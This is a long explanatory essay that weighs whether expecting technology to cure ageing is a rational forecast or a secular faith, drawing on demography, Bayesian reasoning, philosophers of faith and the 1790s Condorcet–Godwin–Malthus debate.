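# Is the belief that technology will cure ageing a rational expectation or a secular faith?

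## What do people mean when they say technology will cure ageing?

Ageing is the bodily decline that makes a person's risk of death rise with age. Some scientists, technologists and campaigners expect medicine to stop or reverse it, and some of those expect to be alive when it does. Critics since Thomas Malthus, the English economist who wrote about the subject in 1798, have called this expectation a religious longing presented as science. The debate has intensified in the last few years, as leaders of large AI companies have begun to talk about ending disease and even death.

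"Curing ageing" has no settled meaning. *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, by the science writer Andrew Steele (2026), uses "cured" in its title but early on sets immortality aside as "very, very hard" and turns to how soon people might live "substantially longer, healthier lives". A reader could consistently accept the idea of longer, healthier lives and reject that of immortality. Much of the argument about whether the belief is reasonable depends on which idea the believer means, and a few terms from demography help to distinguish them.

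### Measuring ageing and length of life

The mortality rate is the chance that a person of a given age dies within the year. It is fairly high for newborns, lowest at around ten, and from early adulthood it climbs for the rest of life. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that the climb has a simple shape: adult mortality rates rise by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. Demographers write the Gompertz law as

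m(x) = A·exp(bx)

where m(x) is the mortality rate at age x, A sets the overall level of risk, and b sets how steeply the risk rises. In later adult life b is near 0.1 a year. That means about 10.5 per cent more risk with every birthday, and a doubling roughly every seven years (ln 2 divided by 0.1 is 6.9). Three doublings separate a person of 60 from one of 81, whose risk is therefore about eight times as high. The law is a summary of death records and contains no account of what goes wrong in the body. It fails for children, and demographers still argue over whether the curve flattens at extreme ages.

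Period life expectancy is the average length of life if this year's mortality rates at every age stayed fixed. Demographers can also calculate the average years remaining at a given age. In the US Social Security Administration's table, as 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026) reports it, a man of 60 has another 21.79 years and a man of 61 another 21.04. For women the figures are 24.73 and 23.90. A man who lives from 60 to 61 loses only three quarters of a year of remaining life expectancy, because he has survived the risk of dying at 60.

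Cohort life expectancy, by contrast, is the average time that people born in a particular year actually live. Nobody knows it for certain until nearly all of them have died, so before then it includes a forecast. Steele gives an example of why the two figures differ. A child of the 1950s avoids polio thanks to a new vaccine, takes statins for high cholesterol in the 2000s, and so survives to receive a cancer treatment of the 2020s. A period table from the 1950s does not account for statins. When medicine improves, people on average outlive the period figure for their year of birth, so anyone who reads that figure as a personal forecast will be too pessimistic.

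Maximum lifespan is the greatest verified age that any member of a species has reached. For humans it is 122, the age at which the Frenchwoman Jeanne Calment died. That is the record so far, and biologists still debate whether there is a limit to how long humans can live. Steele notes that many estimates of the limit are around 150 years.

People often confuse average life expectancy with the longest age anyone has reached. Friend (2025), in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, writes that "our life spans have roughly doubled since 1900" and credits antibiotics and better sanitation. Life expectancy did double, largely because far fewer children died, but a few people were already living past 100 in 1900. Others make the opposite mistake and treat Calment's record age as one that whole countries could reach. The epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky, in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been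 Accomplished*, compares this to supposing that everyone can run a mile in four minutes because some people do.

### Slowing, stopping and reversing

The Gompertz curve can be used to define fairly precisely the different things a "cure" might do. A treatment that slows ageing lowers b, so risk still rises with age, but more slowly. A treatment that stops ageing sets b to zero, so the patient's risk stays at its level at the time of treatment.

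Stopping ageing would add only modestly to the lives of people who are already old. An eighty-year-old in a rich country has about a 1 in 20 chance of dying within a year. Someone whose yearly risk stayed at that level would live another 20 years on average, around twice what an eighty-year-old can expect now. Reversing ageing means lowering the risk, so that someone of 80 has the risk of someone of 40. Anyone who is already old and hopes to live for centuries needs reversal.

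Ending disease is another aim, and AI executives mention it more often than ageing. Steele reports that Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, has said the end of disease is "within reach", perhaps within a decade or so. More than thirty years ago, Olshansky and colleagues calculated how much life expectancy would rise if diseases were cured but ageing continued as before. Curing cancer would add about three years and curing heart disease about four and a half. Curing all fatal diseases together would bring life expectancy at birth to about 90.

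The Gompertz law explains why those gains look so small. An adult's risk of death doubles every seven years, so a drug that halved the risk at every age would give each patient the risk of someone seven years younger, and add roughly seven years of life. A patient who survives a heart attack at 85 still has an 85-year-old's kidneys, lungs and immune system. An optimist can fairly reply that nobody could cure every disease of old age without treating the underlying decline. If that is right, disease and ageing would end together, but "ending disease" would then be a much bigger promise than it sounds.

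### How long would people live without ageing?

People would still die if ageing were cured. If they never aged but each faced a constant 1 in 1,000 risk of dying in any year, they would live another 1,000 years on average (1 divided by 0.001). Half of them would die within about 693 years, since 0.999 to the power 693 is about one half. The mean is higher than this median because a minority would live much longer, with about one in twenty still alive after 3,000 years.

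A yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 is about right for Americans in their twenties. Drug overdoses, guns and road crashes cause many of these deaths. In Britain, the risk for people in their mid-twenties is roughly 1 in 2,500, with men at more than twice the risk of women. If the British risk never changed, people would live another 2,500 years on average, and half would live at least another 1,730 or so. Of every hundred British 25-year-olds who stopped ageing, about 96 would reach 125 and so outlive Jeanne Calment.

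These calculations assume that nothing else changes, which is doubtful over 2,000 years. Some deaths among people in their twenties come from cancers and inherited conditions that medicine might also eliminate. People who expected to live another thousand years might also avoid risks such as riding motorcycles. On the other hand, the calculations treat each death as a separate accident, while a war or a pandemic kills many people at once.

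The American futurist Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist, still expects people to die from accidents, violence, disasters and infections, according to *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026). He also predicts, in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (Kurzweil, 2024), that by the mid-2040s people will be able to copy their minds to computers and restore them after the body dies. That would come close to abolishing death if the restored copy is the same person, which Kurzweil grants is a philosophical question. But copying minds has little to do with ageing, and a reader can think the idea absurd and still believe that medicine will stop ageing.

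### Four claims of increasing strength

Once "ageing" and "cure" have a fixed sense, four different beliefs remain that people express in nearly the same words.

- The possibility claim: ageing can be stopped.
- The eventual claim: it will be stopped some day.
- The dated claim: it will be stopped by a stated year.
- The personal claim: the person who holds the belief will benefit.

Each claim adds something to the one before, so a consistent believer's credence (how probable they think a claim is, from 0 to 1) cannot rise from one claim to the next, and it can fall quickly. Suppose someone gives the possibility claim a credence of 0.9. She thinks it 0.8 likely that people will some day stop ageing if it can be stopped, 0.3 likely that they will do so by 2050 if they ever do, and 0.5 likely that she will benefit if they do it by 2050. Her credences in the four claims are then 0.9, 0.72, about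 0.22 and about 0.11, so she should expect not to benefit from a cure even though she is close to certain that one is possible.

Evidence for one claim may give very little support to the next. In the 1990s biologists found that a mutation in a single gene doubled the lifespan of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. This was good evidence that the pace of ageing can be changed, at least in worms. According to Friend, two researchers in the field, Simon Melov and Gordon Lithgow, later wrote predictions on a bar napkin. Lithgow predicted that mammals' lifespans would double within five years, and Melov thought they would more than double. Those predictions also depended on how fast research would move, and the worm finding was not evidence of that. Looking back, Melov said that the horizon for huge breakthroughs "has never gotten any closer".

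The claim that a cure for ageing will eventually arrive needs more support than the claim that one is possible, because somebody has to pay for the work, governments have to permit it, and civilisation has to last long enough for researchers to finish.

The personal claim depends on facts about the believer. Kurzweil is 78, so a cure that would arrive in plenty of time for a student could come too late for him. The treatment must also work on a body as old as the believer's will be by then, and the believer must be able to get it. Kurzweil answers the worry that only the rich will benefit by noting that mobile phones also began as expensive devices that worked badly, and billions of people now have them. This reply has some force for society in the long run, but less for a person of 78, who may not live until the price falls. Steele compares someone in this position to an elf in Tolkien who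 oversleeps and just misses the last ship to the Undying Lands.

The idea of "longevity escape velocity", a phrase Friend credits the theorist Aubrey de Grey with coining in 2004, makes the personal claim less demanding than it looks. Escape velocity is the pace of medical progress at which a person's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking as the years pass. At that pace, each treatment only has to keep the patient alive until the next one arrives, so a person of 60 today might reach a cure that is still many decades off, provided progress never stalls for long.

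Writers define "escape velocity" differently, which affects how the claim can be tested. Steele defines it as life expectancy rising by more than a year per year, which would show up in national statistics. Kurzweil's 2024 version applies only to "the most diligent and informed people", who could in principle gain a year every year while the national figures barely moved. Escape velocity is also easily confused with a cure. The headline on Gefen's article says ageing will be defeated by 2032, but that is the year in which Kurzweil expects escape velocity. In 2024 Kurzweil predicted escape velocity at around 2030 and the power to overcome ageing, for the most part, at the end of the 2030s.

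### Who claims what

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, makes the possibility claim. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) quotes him as calling "death becoming a choice" possible, but his date of 12 to 18 months is for "significant strides" against disease. De Grey's programme treats ageing as an engineering problem of repairing accumulated damage, according to The Week's *The quest for immortality* (2026). He makes a dated claim with a probability attached. In 2021 he gave escape velocity a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, according to the encyclopedia article *Longevity escape velocity*. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a dated claim about the speed of research, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Friend adds that Amodei has speculated about a doubled human lifespan, which would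 be a vast change but would not stop ageing.

Kurzweil goes furthest, giving a date by which he expects anyone still alive to benefit. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) quotes him as saying that by 2032 people will "get back at least a year" for each year they live, though he has given 2029 or 2030 in other statements.

Olshansky, the most prominent sceptic, rejects the dated claim and dismisses escape velocity as "voodoo demography" in remarks that 24 Канал relays. Yet he also writes that research has shown ageing to be "inherently modifiable", and he wants more money spent on modifying it to give people extra healthy years. That is weaker than the possibility claim, since medicine may be unable to stop a process that it can slow. Still, he and Kurzweil agree that ageing is a proper target for medicine, and they disagree most sharply over how much medicine can achieve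 and how soon.

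## What separates a rational expectation from faith or wishful thinking?

Kurzweil and Olshansky cannot both be right about 2032, but either could be reasonable and still be wrong. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance has made no mistake if the day stays dry. Whether a belief is rational depends on how well it fits the evidence the believer has at the time. Suppose Martin, who is 60, is 90 per cent sure that medicine will stop ageing by 2045, and has stopped paying into his pension because he expects to be fit for work indefinitely.

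### Credence and base rates

A rational expectation starts from a base rate, meaning how often things of the same kind have happened before, and then changes with the evidence. Suppose one in ten drugs of a certain type has worked. Before anyone tests a new one, 0.1 is a sensible credence that it works. A small trial then gives an encouraging result, as such trials do for 80 per cent of the drugs that work and 20 per cent of those that don't. Of every 100 such drugs, 10 work and 8 of them look encouraging, while 90 don't work and 18 of those look encouraging too. Only 8 of the 26 encouraging drugs work, so the credence should rise to about 0.31. Someone who forgot the base rate might hear "80 per cent" and feel nearly certain that the drug works.

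Evidence must be able to lower a credence as well as raise it. In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2012) describes a person whose credence in rain is 0.6. This person thinks there is a 65 per cent chance that the weatherman will predict rain, which would raise the credence to 0.9. If he doesn't predict rain, the credence must fall to about 0.05, because the two possible credences, weighted by their chances, must average 0.6. In the same way, if a successful trial in mice would make Martin more confident, a failed one must make him less so. A long silence when he had expected results should also lower his confidence.

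Choosing a base rate for ageing is difficult. Nobody has ever stopped ageing in a human, so counting past successes gives a rate of zero. Martin might prefer to compare ageing with diseases that doctors once could not treat, and a sceptic might compare his forecast with earlier promises of very long life. In his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*, the English mathematician William Clifford held that people may go beyond their experience only by assuming that what they don't know is like what they do know. That is a good rule, but it doesn't settle which known things a cure for ageing is like. A sensible person tries several comparisons and sees how far the answers differ. Someone who keeps only the comparison that gives the most welcome answer has made a mistake before seeing any new evidence.

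Consistency alone is too weak a standard. Buchak points out that a man can consistently believe that aliens have abducted him, so long as he also believes that his evidence supports this. Buchak calls such a belief "rational" and reserves "reasonable" for beliefs that meet a stricter standard. Critics of life extension usually have the stricter standard in mind, as does anyone who thinks that base rates should limit Martin's starting point.

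Dated claims call for extra care because they usually need several things to happen in turn. Suppose that a cure by 2045 requires three steps:

- Researchers reverse ageing in old mice by the early 2030s (chance 0.8).
- The same approach works in people, given that it works in mice (0.5).
- Companies and regulators get it to patients by 2045, given that it works in people (0.3).

The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Adding just 0.1 to each step nearly doubles the total, to about 0.22. A headline result, such as researchers reversing ageing in mice, would raise the first chance to 1 but the total only to 0.15. Martin's 0.9 would require the three steps to average about 0.97 each.

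An optimist can fairly object that this counts only one route to a cure. A second, independent route with the same chance would raise the probability that at least one succeeds to about 0.23. Reaching 0.9 would take about 18 such routes, though, and they would not really be independent, because they would all depend on the same human biology, much the same regulators and a limited pool of money.

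### Clifford and James on believing beyond the evidence

Clifford begins with a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts whether it is seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has come through many storms and that Providence will look after the families on board, until he sincerely believes that it is safe. The ship sinks and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

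The earlier voyages do give the shipowner some evidence. His fault is that he stops looking once he has found enough to quiet his doubts. Clifford would therefore want to know how Martin arrived at his figure of 90 per cent. If Martin has read only optimists and avoided their critics, he would still be at fault even if a cure arrived in 2040. Clifford does let people rely on others who know the subject and speak honestly. Martin can therefore take a biologist's word for the results of a mouse experiment, but it is hard to think of anyone who knows what doctors will be prescribing in 2045.

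According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford's considered view may be milder than his rule, which sounds as though it would stop anyone from attempting anything uncertain. He thinks people sometimes have a duty to act on probabilities without believing, because acting is how they get the evidence they lack. A charity that gives a drug a 1 in 20 chance of working can pay for the trial without believing that the drug works. The rule is also less harsh when stated in terms of credence, because weak evidence then supports a low credence, where Clifford seems to demand no belief at all.

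The American philosopher William James replied in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe* that people have two duties, to gain truth and to avoid error, and that Clifford had given all the weight to the second. James compares this to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. He says the fear of being fooled is also a passion, and that we have no special reason to follow it over hope. This applies to sceptics about life extension, who may care more about not looking gullible than about estimating the odds correctly.

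James allows a person to let feeling decide between two hypotheses only when the choice is live, forced and momentous, and the evidence by its nature cannot settle it. A choice is *live* if both hypotheses seem real possibilities to the person choosing, *forced* if there is no way to avoid choosing, and *momentous* if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision cannot be undone.

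Martin's belief does not qualify. The choice is live for him and may be momentous, but it is not forced, because he can give the claim a credence of 0.12 instead of picking between "it will happen by 2045" and "it won't". Evidence can also settle the matter, by 2045 at the latest. James says that scientific questions are seldom forced, and that the wise attitude to them is a sceptical balance. Some decisions that depend on the claim may well be forced, such as whether a dying patient joins a trial this month, but the patient can join without believing that the treatment will work.

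James allows an exception, which helps the believers a little, for cases where faith in a fact helps to create it. A few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If the passengers trusted one another to rise together, nobody would try to rob them. Research on ageing is partly like this. Investors, scientists and regulators may each hold back until they expect the others to join in, so confidence could bring a cure forward. In the three-step example, confidence might raise the chance that a working treatment reaches patients in time. It could not affect the middle step, because whether a drug that works in mice also works in people doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

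James also thinks science needs partisans. He believes the most useful investigator is eager for one side to be right and equally nervous about being deceived. That describes a good researcher on ageing quite well, and it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks wanting a cure disqualifies a scientist from looking for one.

### Faith as commitment

In two recent philosophical accounts, faith depends more on what a person is prepared to do than on how confident they are. Both accounts reject the common definition of faith as belief without evidence, under which faith cannot be rational.

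For Buchak, faith always involves a risky act, one that turns out better than the alternative if some claim is true and worse if it is false. A person has faith in the claim if she performs the act and would rather commit to it now than look at more evidence before deciding. Buchak imagines two women, Ann and Erin, who are both 90 per cent sure that Dan can keep a secret. Ann tells him her secret. Erin first asks someone else whether Dan is trustworthy, and then tells him hers. Only Ann has shown faith, even though both women have the same credence and perform the same act.

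Buchak thinks this can be rational, and a small calculation shows when. In her main example, the risky act is worth 10 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, while the safe alternative is worth 1 either way. The risky act is the better choice whenever the credence is above 0.1. Suppose a patient could spend her savings on an experimental treatment that she thinks has a 0.12 chance of working. If she goes ahead at once, her expected value is 1.2, slightly more than the safe option. But suppose she could first get a free expert review, with a one-in-three chance of raising her credence to 0.3 and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 0.03. She would go ahead after a good review, with an expected value of 3, and keep her savings after a bad one, with a value of 1. Her expected value with the review is about 1.67, so refusing it would be foolish.

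At a credence of 0.9, however, a review that could move the patient only to 0.95 or 0.5 would not change what she does. It would therefore have no value to her, and she would do better to skip it if waiting had any downside. Buchak concludes that faith is more likely to be rational when the credence is already high, when delay is harmful, and when any evidence against the claim would be inconclusive.

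Martin takes a risk by giving up his pension. On Buchak's account, he has faith if he prefers to commit now, whatever next year's trials show. If he reads every trial and would restart the payments after a bad one, he does not have faith, however confident he is. Ignoring the trials might be rational at a credence of 0.9, but Buchak adds that the evidence must support that credence, and Martin has not shown that it does.

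The requirement about inconclusive evidence separates open-ended claims about ageing from claims with a deadline. A failed drug is weak evidence about whether anyone will ever stop ageing, so a scientist could reasonably stay committed to that goal through many failures. Buchak (2017), in *Faith and Steadfastness in the Face of Counter-evidence*, argues that faith has a purpose in such cases, since it lets people finish long, risky projects they would otherwise abandon. Repeated failures do count against a claim that ageing will be stopped by a given date, because they use up the time available.

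Howard-Snyder (2013), in *Propositional Faith*, separates faith from confidence even further. He opens with a football fan whose team is losing 21–3 in the Super Bowl, and who says he doesn't believe they will win but has faith that they will. Howard-Snyder also describes his own attempt to walk from Mexico to Canada. After 500 miles he could not guess how likely he was to finish, yet each morning he headed north on the assumption that he would. On this account, a person has faith that something is so if she thinks it would be good, wants it, takes some positive stance towards its truth, and does not give up easily when contrary evidence appears. The positive stance can be belief, but assuming the thing for practical purposes is enough. So a person can have faith in something while in doubt about it, but not while thinking it false.

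The stubbornness that Howard-Snyder requires for faith can lie in what a person does rather than in what she believes. A campaign volunteer who learns that her candidate is slipping in the polls can lower her estimate of his chances and still spend an evening each week talking to undecided voters. She shows faith, and her reasoning is sound. Faith is also compatible with strong evidence. If a doctor tells a girl that her father's cancer has such a good prognosis that she should plan for him to walk her down the aisle, she can have faith that he will.

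Martin wants a cure, thinks it would be good and believes it is coming, so Howard-Snyder would say he has faith unless a few setbacks would dishearten him. A biologist who is quite unsure whether anyone will stop ageing, but who would keep working through ten failed trials, may have more faith than Martin despite being much less confident. Someone who gives the 2045 claim a credence of 0.12 presumably thinks it false and so lacks faith in it, but she can still hope it is true, since hope does not require thinking the outcome likely.

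### Freud on illusion

A different charge against Martin is that he believes in a cure because he wants one. Sigmund Freud gave this charge its classic form in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), a book about religion. Freud calls a belief an illusion when a wish plays a prominent part in causing it, whether or not the belief is true. He gives the example of a poor girl who believes that a prince will come and marry her, and notes that such things have happened.

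Freud distinguishes illusions, which are driven by wishes, from ordinary errors. Aristotle was merely mistaken in thinking that vermin came from dung, since he had no particular wish for it to be true. Columbus badly wanted a new sea route to India, so his false belief that he had found one was also an illusion. Freud calls a belief a delusion if it conflicts with reality, but he admits that people will draw the line between illusion and delusion in different places, depending on how probable they think the belief is.

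Freud offered the alchemists' belief that other metals could be turned into gold as an example of an illusion that might come true. Physicists have since done it, in minute amounts and at great expense. The alchemists' belief was still unreasonable, because they had no good evidence for it and their methods were nothing like the one that worked. Life-extensionists could likewise turn out to be right without having had good reasons for their belief. Freud doubted that anyone would ever find a remedy for death, but on his account a belief in one could be both an illusion and true.

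Calling Martin's belief an illusion is therefore a weaker criticism than it seems. Wishful thinking is a more serious charge. It means believing something more firmly than the evidence warrants because one wants it to be true. Anyone who makes the charge has to show both that the belief goes beyond the evidence and that the wish is the reason. Evidence about people's motives is relevant only to the second part. If a woman first looks into ageing research because she is afraid of dying, but then carefully works out how confident to be that it will succeed, she need not be guilty of wishful thinking. James made much the same point when he said that a hypothesis may come from passion or accident, and that what matters is whether later experience keeps confirming it.

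Freud applied a test of this sort to himself. An imagined opponent accuses him of having his own illusion, the hope that reason will one day replace religion. Freud concedes that this may be so, but insists that he and those who think like him would give up their illusions if experience contradicted them. He was right to judge a belief by whether its holders would give it up on those grounds, though it is unclear whether he and the others would have.

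### Three senses of "secular faith"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may be apt to speak of the faith of a humanist or even an atheist, so "secular faith" is not an odd phrase. But critics who apply it to life extension may mean any of three things, which imply very different conclusions about whether the belief is reasonable.

Some people who call the belief a faith mean that it descends from religion, with the hope of stopping ageing a remnant of the Christian hope of eternal life. Even if that history is right, it shows little about whether the belief is reasonable. Chemistry developed partly from alchemy, and that is no reason to doubt the periodic table. The belief's origin matters only if people still hold it for the old religious reasons. Someone whose only grounds were an inherited feeling that history must end in salvation would be at fault for lacking evidence,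 and would be equally at fault if the feeling had come from science fiction.

Others mean that the belief functions like a religion, comforting people who are afraid of death or giving them a community and a purpose. True beliefs can also do this. The girl in Howard-Snyder's example finds great comfort in her father's prognosis, and the prognosis is sound. Comfort does give people a motive to believe too much, which is a reason to check their reasoning more carefully than usual. But the reasoning still has to be checked, and it may be sound.

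Only the third sense, that people hold the belief more firmly than the evidence supports, bears directly on rationality. If Martin's credence is 0.9 but his evidence supports only 0.12, he is being unreasonable, whatever the belief's origins and however little it comforts him. If his evidence supported 0.9, he would be reasonable even if he met weekly with other believers, as in a church. A person can also have both a rational expectation and faith in Buchak's or Howard-Snyder's sense, by holding the credence that the evidence supports and staying committed to the work when it goes badly.

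### Five tests

It is rarely possible to observe directly whether someone holds a belief because of the evidence or because they want it to be true. But what people say and do gives some indication, and five questions are especially useful.

1. Is a probability stated? "Ageing will be over by 2045" leaves the listener to guess whether the speaker means 55 per cent or 99. De Grey's 50 per cent chance of escape velocity by 2036 may be far too high, but at least it says how much he expects to be wrong.

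2. Is the probability in proportion to the evidence? One way to check is to break the forecast into steps and see what each would have to be. Martin's 0.9 needs near-certainty at every stage, including stages that depend on regulators and on experiments that nobody has done. People should also apply this test to very low figures. A sceptic who gives a cure by 2100 one chance in a million needs strong evidence too.

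3. Does it fall after bad news? Bad news includes nothing happening. De Grey gave his forecast in 2021. If he had spread his 50 per cent evenly over the fifteen years to 2036, then by 2026, with a third of the time gone and no escape velocity, it should have fallen to 40 per cent unless other news had pushed it back up. The fall would be smaller if he had always expected the breakthrough to come late. But a believer whose confidence stays the same while the date keeps moving back is not responding to evidence.

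4. Is it clear what would count against it? A believer should be able to say in advance which results would change her mind, for instance that no treatment had made old mice live much longer by 2035. Kurzweil's version of escape velocity does badly here, because any death can be put down to a lack of diligence.

5. Are unwelcome forecasts judged by the same standard? Someone who trusts a mouse study when the mice live longer should trust an equally good one when they get tumours. Someone who expects rapid progress in AI to deliver a cure should take just as seriously the forecast that it will help people to make new pathogens, which would kill the unageing along with everyone else. Sceptics can fail this test too, by demanding trials in humans before they accept any good news and settling for a shaky extrapolation when the news is bad.

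## How did Condorcet, Godwin and Malthus argue the question in the 1790s?

Three writers were already applying tests like these in the 1790s, long before there was a science of ageing. They disagreed about how far past experience lets anyone predict longer lives. The marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, and William Godwin, an English political philosopher, thought human life might lengthen beyond any limit they could name. Malthus, a clergyman and economist, thought they had reasoned badly and suspected that a wish for immortality had distorted their thinking.

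### Condorcet's forecast

Condorcet wrote his last book, *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795), while hiding from the French revolutionary government, and died soon after his arrest in 1794. He opens the final part, on the future, by arguing that even the wisest people have only past experience to guide them, and that a philosopher may therefore forecast from history, provided he claims no more certainty than his observations can support.

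Condorcet discusses length of life near the end, after long discussions of equality, education and war. In the 1796 English translation of this part, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he expects people to live longer thanks to better food and housing, moderate exercise, and an end to both extreme poverty and extreme wealth. He also expects medicine to eventually stop infectious diseases, and probably almost all others. He then asks whether it would be absurd to suppose that people will one day die only from extraordinary accidents or from a slow decay of their powers, and that the time between birth and this decay has "no assignable limit". But he also writes, "Certainly man will not become immortal".

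Condorcet gives no date for this. His claim is also weaker than the claim that ageing will stop, because he expects people to still decay, but later and later.

Condorcet calls the future length of life "indefinite", and he gives the word two senses. Average life might lengthen forever while approaching a limit it never passes, or it might eventually exceed any given number of years. Suppose the average life lasts 40 years and each century adds half as much as the century before: 10 years, then 5, then 2.5. Life then lengthens forever without reaching 60. If the gains are instead 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the first two are the same, but there is no limit to how long the average life can become.

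Condorcet says that nobody knows which kind of law applies to human life, or even whether nature has set a limit to it. He claims only that the average lifespan will keep rising forever, unless some physical upheaval of the world prevents it.

For anyone hoping to live a long time, how fast life lengthens and where any ceiling lies matter more than whether a ceiling exists. In the second example, the average lifespan has no limit but would take more than 10^41 centuries to reach 1,000 years. Such a person would be far better off with a ceiling of 5,000 years that people approached quickly.

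Most of the improvements Condorcet lists prevent early deaths, which raises the average length of life without delaying old age. To show that the body will also wear out later, he needs a further argument, and he offers only a suggestion, drawn from the breeding of domestic animals, that parents might pass physical improvements on to their children.

### Godwin and the power of the mind

Godwin had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument before Condorcet's book appeared. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he argues that the mind already has some control over the body. If the mind is naturally progressive, he writes, that control "infallibly will, extend beyond any bounds we are able to prescribe to it", barring some extraordinary disaster.

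Godwin gives his evidence at length in the third edition of *Political Justice* (1798). He begins with Benjamin Franklin's conjecture that "mind will one day become omnipotent over matter". Franklin seems to have been thinking of labour-saving machines, but Godwin asks why our own bodies should be an exception. He argues that good news can cure a minor illness, and that a man who walks twenty miles with an absorbing purpose arrives fresh, while the same walk in a listless mood exhausts him. He thinks adults grow stiff partly because they give up the habits of youth and load themselves with cares. Cheerfulness, in his view, keeps the body vigorous, and its surest source is benevolence. He adds that some movements that were once involuntary have come under the control of the will, so perhaps the circulation of the blood will too.

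Godwin puts all this in an appendix, calls it conjecture, and says that the rest of his system would still hold if it were false. He also says that it would be "idle to talk of the absolute immortality of man". He doesn't expect overcrowding, because he thinks long-lived people will lose interest in sex and stop having children. Malthus, famous for arguing that population tends to outrun food, remarks that Godwin's forecast would make overcrowding worse, but he thinks the case against very long life is strong enough without this objection.

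Malthus replied to the story of the walk that doubling the man's motive might send him another twenty miles, and quadrupling it might send him out a third time, but the distance would eventually depend on muscle. He had also noticed that he came home much fresher after a good day's shooting than after a bad one, but was just as stiff the next morning. If the excitement had prevented his fatigue rather than just taking his mind off it, he should have felt better the next day as well.

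### Does an unknown limit mean no limit?

Malthus makes his main logical objection in the chapter on Condorcet in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He accuses Condorcet of reasoning that because nobody can say exactly where the limit of human life lies, life may lengthen forever. He tests this reasoning on the breeding of animals and plants, which Condorcet had cited as evidence that living things can improve.

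Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and legs. They had a maxim that one could breed to any degree of refinement, because some lambs always show the desired qualities more strongly than their parents. Malthus argues that if this were true without limit, breeders could go on until the head and legs practically vanished. He considers that absurd and concludes that there must be a limit, even though nobody can say where it is. He is sure at least that the head and legs would never be as small as a rat's.

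Malthus makes the same point about flowers. A gardener would be presumptuous to claim to have seen the finest carnation that anyone could ever grow, but can safely say that no carnation will reach the size of a large cabbage. In both cases there is a limit, even though it is "undefined".

Malthus's argument is logically correct. Sheep have improved, and nobody can say exactly where the improvement must stop, yet it must stop somewhere. The same premises therefore cannot show that human life has no limit. Godwin made this mistake in 1793 when he reasoned from a little power over the body to unlimited power over it.

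Malthus's criticism applies only partly to Condorcet. On length of life, Condorcet says he doesn't know whether there is a limit, which is close to Malthus's own distinction between having no limit and having an undefined one. But in the introduction to the same book he promises to show that nature "has set no term to the perfection of human faculties". His evidence supports neither that claim nor his confidence that the average length of life will rise forever, because a trend can stop, as when sheep bred for small heads, Malthus's example, reach a point where their heads no longer shrink.

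Malthus has shown that the conclusion doesn't follow, but it could still be true. He can be certain about the sheep because a living sheep needs a head, and about the carnation because its stalk is too weak to hold up a flower the size of a cabbage. He has no such physical reason in the human case. He admits that the reasons why plants die are "perfectly unknown", and says that he believes people are mortal only because experience has always shown it. He also never names an age that nobody will reach, as he used the rat and the cabbage to name sizes that the sheep and the carnation would never reach, so a reader can't use his argument to judge whether to expect people to live to 150.

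Malthus's opponents can take some support from his carnation example. He remarks that many materials other than the carnation's stalk could support a flower as big as a cabbage. The weakness is therefore in the stalk, and a gardener could get round that obstacle with a piece of wire. De Grey's plan to repair the body's accumulated damage is a roughly similar attempt. Whether it could work is a biological question that nobody can answer by thinking about how breeders have changed sheep.

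To his credit, Malthus says he would change his mind if he saw clear proof of "a decided progress towards an illimitable extent of life". But no evidence could meet this standard if it is taken literally, because any run of gains fits both of Condorcet's laws. In the example above, average life is 55 after two centuries whether or not there is a ceiling. A fairer standard would be whether people were living longer at all, and whether the oldest were too.

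Since 1798 average life expectancy in rich countries has roughly doubled, to about 80. The longest lives have lengthened much less. Condorcet was therefore right that the average would rise, largely for the reasons he gave, but Malthus could still say that nobody has shown the natural span to be unlimited.

### Would Malthus's rule have excluded real inventions?

Malthus's broader objection to Godwin is that a conjecture with no support in past experience is no better than the claims of Richard Brothers, a former naval officer who had proclaimed himself a prophet. He gives the example of a prediction that people will eventually have eyes and hands behind them as well as in front. He would agree that these would be useful but would not believe the prediction, because nothing in the past suggests that it will happen. He sees no better evidence that people will become immortal on earth.

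Godwin had anticipated this objection. He argued that Europeans in the time of Achilles would have found the prediction of eclipses as incredible as perpetual youth, so our own disbelief proves little. Malthus replied that such people would have been equally amazed by a watch and by a perpetual motion machine. Watches are now common, but nobody has ever built a perpetual motion machine. Godwin listed only wonders that came true, so his examples don't show how often seemingly incredible things turn out to be possible.

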